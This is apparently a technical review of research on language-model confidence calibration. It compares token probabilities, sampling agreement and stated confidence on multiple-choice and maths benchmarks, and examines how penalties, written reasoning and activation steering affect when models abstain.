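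A lower ECE can be misleading, as a comparison of MedGemma with Gemma shows. Over all eight exams, the medical training lowered mean confidence by 0.047 and ECE by 0.026, but accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points and AUROC barely changed (a difference of 0.002). MedGemma was less confident overall but no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

The team left a question blank when the model's estimated chance of being right was below 25%. They based this estimate on the model's results on the other seven exams, sorting those answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size and calculating the accuracy of each group. They then gave each new answer the accuracy of the group its confidence fell into. They could not use the confidence itself because the top option's confidence is never below 25% on a four-option question, so the model would have answered everything.

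The policy answered every question for all four models on all eight exams, because even the least confident group of answers was right 29% to 47% of the time, depending on the model and the exams used. Leaving the least confident tenth of the answers on each exam blank would have lowered the score in 28 of the 32 cases and raised it by at most 3.7 points in the other four.

Ten groups are fairly coarse, so the lowest might have contained some answers with less than a 25% chance of being right. Leaving those blank would have gained very little, because an answer with a 15% chance loses only 0.4 points on average when a right answer earns 3.

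The result says more about the penalty than about the models' confidence. With four options, the break-even point equals the success rate of a blind guess, so any partial knowledge is a reason to answer. Even a perfectly calibrated model would never gain from a blank, since its chance of being right would never be below 25%. A blank helps only on misleading questions, where the model does worse than chance. (Until the 2014 exam, the MIR had five options, so a blind guess was right 20% of the time and a blank was slightly better.)

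A larger penalty would have changed the outcome. The following table shows how the score per 100 questions would change if each model left blank the 10% of its answers in which it was least confident, assuming the same answers throughout.

| Model | Accuracy of the least confident tenth | Penalty of 1/3 (the MIR) | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.7% | −1.8 | +2.3 | +8.4 |
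| MedGemma 27B | 36.8% | −1.6 | +2.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 44.5% | −2.6 | +1.1 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.3% | −0.7 | +3.9 | +10.9 |

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues present their result as a limit on Kalai and colleagues' proposed remedy, because the MIR has a penalty but still cannot reward a model for identifying its likely errors. This is a good argument against mild penalties, but a weaker one against the proposal itself, which includes thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues make a similar point about hospitals, where a wrong recommendation can be far worse than passing the case to a doctor. The break-even point there would be much higher, and an AUROC of 0.80 could make a real difference.

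### Right answers with unsound reasons

The same study tested whether the models had good reasons for their right answers. It used 108 questions for which doctors had published comments on at least two of the options. Each model had to give a one-sentence clinical reason for accepting or rejecting every option. Llama 3.3 70B then compared these reasons with the doctors' comments.

Many right answers came with at least one unsound reason for rejecting a wrong option. The share was 38% for Qwen3 8B, 19% for Qwen3 14B, 15% for MedGemma and 13% for Gemma 3. For example, one question described a former smoker whose fingertips had recently become swollen, a sign known as clubbing. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer but rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that it does not usually cause clubbing, although it is a classic cause.

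The option probabilities did not distinguish right answers with an unsound reason from the others. Confidence in these answers differed by −0.004 to +0.020, so if anything it was slightly higher. A confidence threshold would not have removed these answers.

The percentages are probably too high. In one case, Llama marked three models' reasons as wrong even though they matched the doctor's, apparently because it misread a double negative. No doctor has checked its other judgements. Asking for reasons also changed the answers. Gemma's accuracy on these questions fell from 77% to 62%, so the reasons it wrote may not explain the answers it gave when it wasn't asked for reasons.

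### Do models use their own confidence?

In both studies, the researchers decided which answers to leave blank. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) instead let the models decide and tested whether their decisions followed their confidence. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, used 1,000 factual questions with four options from the SimpleQA test.

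In the first experiment, GPT-4o had to choose one of the four options and was right 63.7% of the time. The team read its confidence from the token probabilities and corrected it by temperature scaling with a temperature of 4.1. In the second experiment, the team gave the model the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. They told it in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

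GPT-4o then abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. When its confidence in the first experiment was 10 percentage points lower, it was about 12 percentage points more likely to abstain in the second. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. That threshold would suit a penalty of about 3.3 points per wrong answer under the break-even rule.

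The team compared confidence with other possible explanations for abstaining: the question's difficulty, its topic, and how easily a search could find relevant information. Confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, roughly ten times that of any of the others. A one-standard-deviation difference in confidence changed the odds of abstaining by a factor of about 2.7.

But GPT-4o didn't use its confidence very efficiently. Abstaining on more than half of the questions raised its accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%. On a separate set of questions from the same source, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If the AUROC was similar here, keeping only the most confident 43% of its answers should have given an accuracy of over 90%. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, its abstentions would have lowered its score from 27.4 to 16.6 points per 100 questions. They would have raised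 its score only with a penalty above about 1.5.

A common cause could still explain the correlation between confidence and abstention, so the third experiment changed the model's internal state directly. It used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are open to researchers. The team took 25 questions where the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where the preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 correctly. The team calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations while the model worked on 500 new questions.

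| Change to the activations | Abstained | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| None | 28.2% | not given |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

In a statistical analysis, a shift in probability between the four answer options and the option to abstain accounted for 67.1% of the total effect. A change in how the model turned a given confidence into a decision accounted for another 26.2%.

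This is strong evidence that the activations control whether the model abstains, but weaker evidence that they do so through its confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, and measured the shift with the same two probabilities. Gemma output whichever option was most probable, so a shift in probability towards abstaining is almost the same as abstaining more often. An intervention that made abstaining more probable for reasons unrelated to confidence would produce similar results.

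Gemma's confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were correct on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with about 0.80 on the MIR exam. A model's confidence can therefore separate its right answers from its wrong ones well on one test and little better than chance on another.

In a separate step, the team showed each model its own answer and asked it to state its confidence that the answer was right, using one of ten categories. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did, but they helped predict abstention in all four models even after accounting for those probabilities. The decision to abstain therefore depends on more than the option-token probabilities.

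The last experiment comes close to the test that Kalai and colleagues propose, although it had no points or penalties. The model was prompted to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

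Other models responded differently. Gemma almost never abstained at thresholds below 80% when given GPT-4o's prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model came closest to giving its own confidence and the stated threshold equal weight. Llama 3.1 70B had abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second experiment, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. A penalised test would therefore measure both how well a model follows instructions about risk and how well its confidence identifies wrong answers.

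## Confidence in the letter after written reasoning

Most letter probabilities in the experiments so far come from models that answered immediately. Many newer models write out their reasoning before giving the letter. The letter's probability then depends on that text as well as the question, and it is often close to 1 even when the reasoning is wrong.

In the question about the list from 25 to 100, the model gave A (75) a probability of 0.644 when it answered at once. If it first writes "100 − 25 = 75, so the list has 75 numbers", the probability of A might rise to 0.99, because A is the only letter that fits this text. If it writes "100 − 25 + 1 = 76" instead, B might get 0.99. Both are sensible predictions of the next token because the letter follows from the reasoning, but neither indicates whether the reasoning is right.

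### Ten chains of reasoning for one question

Suppose a model answers another question ten times, writing a different chain of reasoning each time. Six chains end in C and four in B, and each gives its own letter a probability of 0.99. Someone who runs the model only once sees a confidence of 0.99, whether the answer is C or B. But before the model has written anything, its chance of answering C is only about 0.60.

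In symbols, with $x$ for the question, $r$ for a chain and $y$ for a letter, the probability of a letter over all chains is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

The last factor is the 0.99 that a single run displays. The sum weights it by how likely the model is to write each chain. No one can list every possible chain, so the ten samples stand in for them. If each chain divides its remaining 0.01 equally among the other three letters, the estimate for C is

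$$\frac{6 \times 0.99 + 4 \times 0.0033}{10} \approx 0.595$$

Suppose the model's reasoning chains split six to four on many questions, and the majority answer is right 60% of the time. If the researcher uses the letter's probability of 0.99 as the confidence in that answer, the ECE is 0.39. If the researcher instead uses the share of chains that reached the answer, 0.6, the ECE is zero.

### Token probabilities and agreement in vision-language models

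In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) compared token probability and answer agreement as measures of confidence for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They ran four open models on four datasets, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, giving 16 pairs of results. Token probability was the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and agreement was the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one.

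Only some of the questions were multiple-choice. MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions, includes options, and the answers are almost always one token long, so its results are the closest to a letter probability. Oxford-IIIT Pet, which asks for the breed of a cat or dog, also appears to have included options, but the model wrote out the option's text. MathVista mixes mathematics questions with and without options, and OK-VQA is open-ended.

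Reasoning raised the ECE of the token probability in 13 of the 16 pairs. For InternVL3 on MathVista, it rose from 0.047 to 0.200. The ECE of agreement fell in all 16 pairs. These are the results for MMMU-Pro:

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Token ECE, direct | Token ECE, reasoning | Agreement ECE, direct | Agreement ECE, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 19.0% | 18.9% | 0.581 | 0.682 | 0.752 | 0.542 |
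| InternVL3 9B | 28.9% | 29.8% | 0.168 | 0.468 | 0.408 | 0.354 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 38.1% | 46.0% | 0.485 | 0.525 | 0.528 | 0.336 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 42.9% | 56.7% | 0.431 | 0.410 | 0.512 | 0.283 |

Qwen3-VL 32B also became more confident, even though its token ECE fell slightly. If all its calibration error is overconfidence, its mean confidence rose from about 0.86 to 0.98, but its accuracy rose more, by almost 14 percentage points. At the same accuracy, a model that was certain of every answer would have had an ECE of 0.433, so the token probability was almost as uninformative as it could be.

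The improvement in agreement is less impressive than 16 out of 16 suggests. Averaged over all pairs, the ECE of agreement fell from 0.34 to 0.24 with reasoning, while the ECE of the token probability rose from 0.25 to 0.32. Agreement after reasoning was therefore about as well calibrated as the token probability without it. Agreement was poorly calibrated at first because, without reasoning, ten sampled letters give only a rough estimate of a probability that the researcher can read directly. For several models, the sampling settings also favoured likely tokens, which makes the answers agree more often.

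Reasoning also affected how well confidence ranked the answers. Welch and colleagues measured this with a score that is 1 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one and about 0 if the order is random. For Qwen3-VL 8B on MMMU-Pro, reasoning lowered the score for token probability from 0.45 to 0.12 and raised the score for agreement from 0.11 to 0.43. On the pet breeds, where reasoning adds little because the task is mostly recognising an animal, the score for agreement fell for all four models, even though its ECE improved.

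The effect was often stronger in a version of Qwen3-VL 8B that its developers had trained to reason. On MathVista, this model was 80.3% accurate, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary version answering directly. But its token probability ranked answers no better than chance, with a score of 0.01, while agreement scored 0.77.

### How the text settles the answer

Welch and colleagues attribute the higher confidence to the model settling on an answer during its reasoning, before it formally gives one. On MathVista, they stopped Qwen3-VL 8B at successive points in its reasoning and measured the probability of the answer it would eventually give. That probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer turned out to be right or wrong. The length of the reasoning does not seem to be the cause, since they found that longer chains went with lower confidence, probably because models write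 more on hard questions.

They also edited the reasoning. In 3,900 OK-VQA responses where the chain already contained the final answer, they replaced each mention of it with a mask and recalculated the answer's probability. The answers themselves stayed the same, so accuracy could not change. These are the ranking scores:

| Dataset | No reasoning | Reasoning | Answer masked | Random words masked |
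|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| MathVista | 0.522 | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, hiding the answer recovered almost all of the lost ranking ability, while hiding random tokens recovered much less. This is good evidence that the model was largely repeating an answer it had already written. On MathVista, hiding the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss. A calculation can determine the result without stating it. For example, "100 − 25 + 1" leads to 76 even if 76 never appears. The negative score for random masking suggests that masking also damages the calculation.

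In a further test on 200 MathVista questions, the model reasoned and answered again several times in the same conversation. After the first round, the probability of its answer was close to 1. The earlier answer remains in the text, so asking a model to reconsider in the same conversation isn't an independent check.

### Answers with a probability of almost exactly 1

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* reports a more extreme version of this with mathematics questions. The model again reasons before it answers, but it gives a free-form numerical answer instead of choosing a letter. Five open models worked on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school-level word problems, and on GSMHard, a harder set. The table compares two of the models on two of the sets. The error rate is the ECE a model would have if it were certain of every answer.

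| Model and dataset | Error rate | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, all tokens in the reply | ECE, true/false probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 0.650 | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSMHard | 0.299 | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.285 |

For Qwen3 4B, and for Qwen3 8B on all three datasets, the ECE of the answer tokens is within 0.001 of the error rate, so their average confidence must have been above 0.99. The largest gap in any bin was practically the same as the ECE, so almost all the answers were in a single bin. The answer probabilities are saturated, meaning they are so close to 1 on every question that they no longer distinguish between questions, at least with ten bins.

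Recalibration replaces a saturated confidence with a value close to the model's accuracy on the calibration questions, which may differ from its accuracy on other questions. For example, a correction fitted to Qwen3 4B's answers on GSMHard raised the model's ECE on GSM8K by 0.24.

The third column uses the average probability of all tokens in the reply, including the reasoning. This average has a lower ECE than the answer tokens for all five models on all three datasets. The paper also charts it over the course of Llama's replies, where it gradually rises in replies that end in a right answer and falls in the others. A doubtful reasoning step leaves some low probabilities in the text, even if the final number then follows automatically.

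But some of the low ECE may be a coincidence. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy was 82.4% and its ECE 0.053, so its mean confidence must have been between 0.77 and 0.88. On GSMHard, its accuracy was only 35%, but its mean confidence was about 0.81 if all the calibration error was overconfidence. The average token probability seems to have stayed near 0.8 while accuracy fell by more than half, so Llama was well calibrated only on the dataset where its accuracy happened to be near 0.8.

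### What the alternatives cost

A researcher who wants a confidence for an answer given after reasoning has several options besides the final letter.

| Confidence | Extra work for each question | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Final letter | None | Yes |
| Average over all tokens in the reply | None | Yes |
| True/false probability | One short follow-up question | Yes |
| Stated confidence | A few more words in the reply | No |
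| Agreement among ten answers | Nine more full replies | No |

Measuring agreement between sampled answers takes by far the most computation. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL 8B wrote about 1,900 tokens of reasoning per MMMU-Pro question, so ten samples take about 19,000 tokens, while a direct answer takes one. The runs are independent, so they can run in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Using fewer samples does reduce it, but ranks the answers less well.

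Ten samples also give a noisy estimate. If the true share is 0.60, the standard error is about 0.15. Choosing the most common answer then inflates the confidence, as choosing the largest of four noisy probabilities does. If a model guesses at random among four letters in each of ten chains, the most common letter has an average share of 0.42 but is right only 25% of the time. With 100 chains, the average share would be about 0.30.

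More samples would not help when the model makes the same mistake every time. If it always subtracts 25 from 100 without adding 1, all ten chains end in A, and agreement is 1.00 even though A is wrong.

The true/false probability takes much less compute, but it can saturate too. In the mathematics results, it was better calibrated than the answer tokens for Llama and almost equally well calibrated for Qwen3 4B. In the vision-language study, which used "yes" and "no", reasoning lowered its ECE in 10 of the 16 pairs and raised it in the other six. In the mathematics study, appending the follow-up question to the existing reply, instead of having the model process everything again, cut the extra token processing by 88% with similar calibration.

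The mathematics study also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which reruns the model on its finished reply with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much its prediction of the answer varies. For Qwen3 4B on GSMHard, this lowered the ECE from 0.298 to 0.188. The method needed about five runs, access to the model's weights, and a dropout rate chosen separately for each model and dataset using questions with known answers.

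### Asking for a percentage

Asking models to state their confidence became popular when the leading chat models did not provide token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to state the probability that their answers were right. The questions were open-ended and covered trivia, science and common misconceptions. For comparison, the team measured agreement among ten answers sampled without written reasoning, which they called the label probability.

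Stated confidence was often better calibrated than agreement. GPT-4's ECE on the trivia questions was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for agreement. On the science questions, the difference was small (0.201 against 0.219), but requiring the model to list four possible answers with a probability for each lowered the ECE of its stated confidence to 0.056. Claude 1's stated confidence, however, was worse calibrated than agreement on two of the three datasets.

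Tian and colleagues concluded that reasoning before the answer didn't improve the calibration of stated confidence. GPT-3.5's ECE on the trivia questions was 0.110 with reasoning and 0.068 when it gave an answer and a confidence together. But with reasoning, the model gave its confidence in a separate second step. Its ECE was 0.131 when it used two steps without reasoning, so the extra step may have raised the error.

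Two 2025 studies of models trained to reason seem to disagree. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six such models with non-reasoning models from the same families. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The team reports that the reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On the non-mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, for example, Qwen2.5 32B had an ECE of 0.230, and a reasoning model built from it had an ECE of 0.039.

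The count is slightly too favourable, because the paper's full results contain four comparisons in which the reasoning model was worse on at least one measure, not three. The figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are also identical on all six datasets, which suggests a copying error. The remaining comparisons still clearly favour the reasoning models.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, were less positive. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five datasets, four of them multiple-choice. The models typically stated a confidence above 85%, even for wrong answers. They then varied how much Claude and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA's science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, the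 ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, which means the models became surer of their wrong answers, since accuracy on those questions is zero.

The two results are compatible because Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less in the same models. Yoon and colleagues also found that forcing a model to continue reasoning did not reliably improve its calibration. On questions that a model always gets wrong, extra confidence can only look harmful. If confidence rose even more on the questions it got right, the model would have become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Mei and colleagues do not report an AUROC, which would have helped settle this.

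Reasoning can improve stated confidence while ruining the letter's probability as a measure of confidence, because the model has to predict different things from the same text. If a chain considers B, rejects it with some hesitation and settles on C, the next letter is almost certainly C, but the hesitation is still a good reason to write "likely" instead of "almost certain".

An experiment by Yoon and colleagues supports this explanation. They used GPT-4.1 to edit a reasoning model's chains of thought, removing the alternatives and changes of mind and keeping only the steps that led to the final answer. The ECE of the model's stated confidence on trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). Removing only the part where the model explicitly assessed its own confidence raised the ECE to just 0.063.

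None of these studies compares a written percentage with sampling agreement on the same multiple-choice questions after reasoning. Sampling agreement has more direct evidence on such questions, from MMMU-Pro, but a written percentage takes so much less compute that it may still be the better choice when there are many questions.

### Options as a clue to confidence

Multiple-choice questions can also distort stated confidence. In a few of the comparisons by Yoon and colleagues, the ordinary models had a higher AUROC than the reasoning models. This was because they tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they chose the closest option instead.

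In the question about the list, a model that miscalculates and gets 74 won't find it among the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The missing answer shows that it made a mistake, so it lowers its confidence slightly and picks 75. A model that gets 75 by forgetting to add 1 finds its answer listed and states 95% confidence. Test-writers often include the results of common mistakes among the options, so checking whether an answer is listed won't catch those mistakes.

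Whether a model's own answer appears among the options can produce a respectable AUROC even when the model's confidence is far too high. Suppose a model finds its answer among the options on 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 of those right. On the other 20, it chooses the closest option and gets 4 right. If its confidence is 0.95 on the first group and 0.85 on the second, its AUROC is 0.69, but its ECE is 0.29. Even when its reasoning reaches an answer that isn't listed, its confidence is 85%, while its accuracy is 20%. If the same questions were open-ended, the model would have no options to check its answer against, and its confidence might not separate right answers from wrong ones at all.
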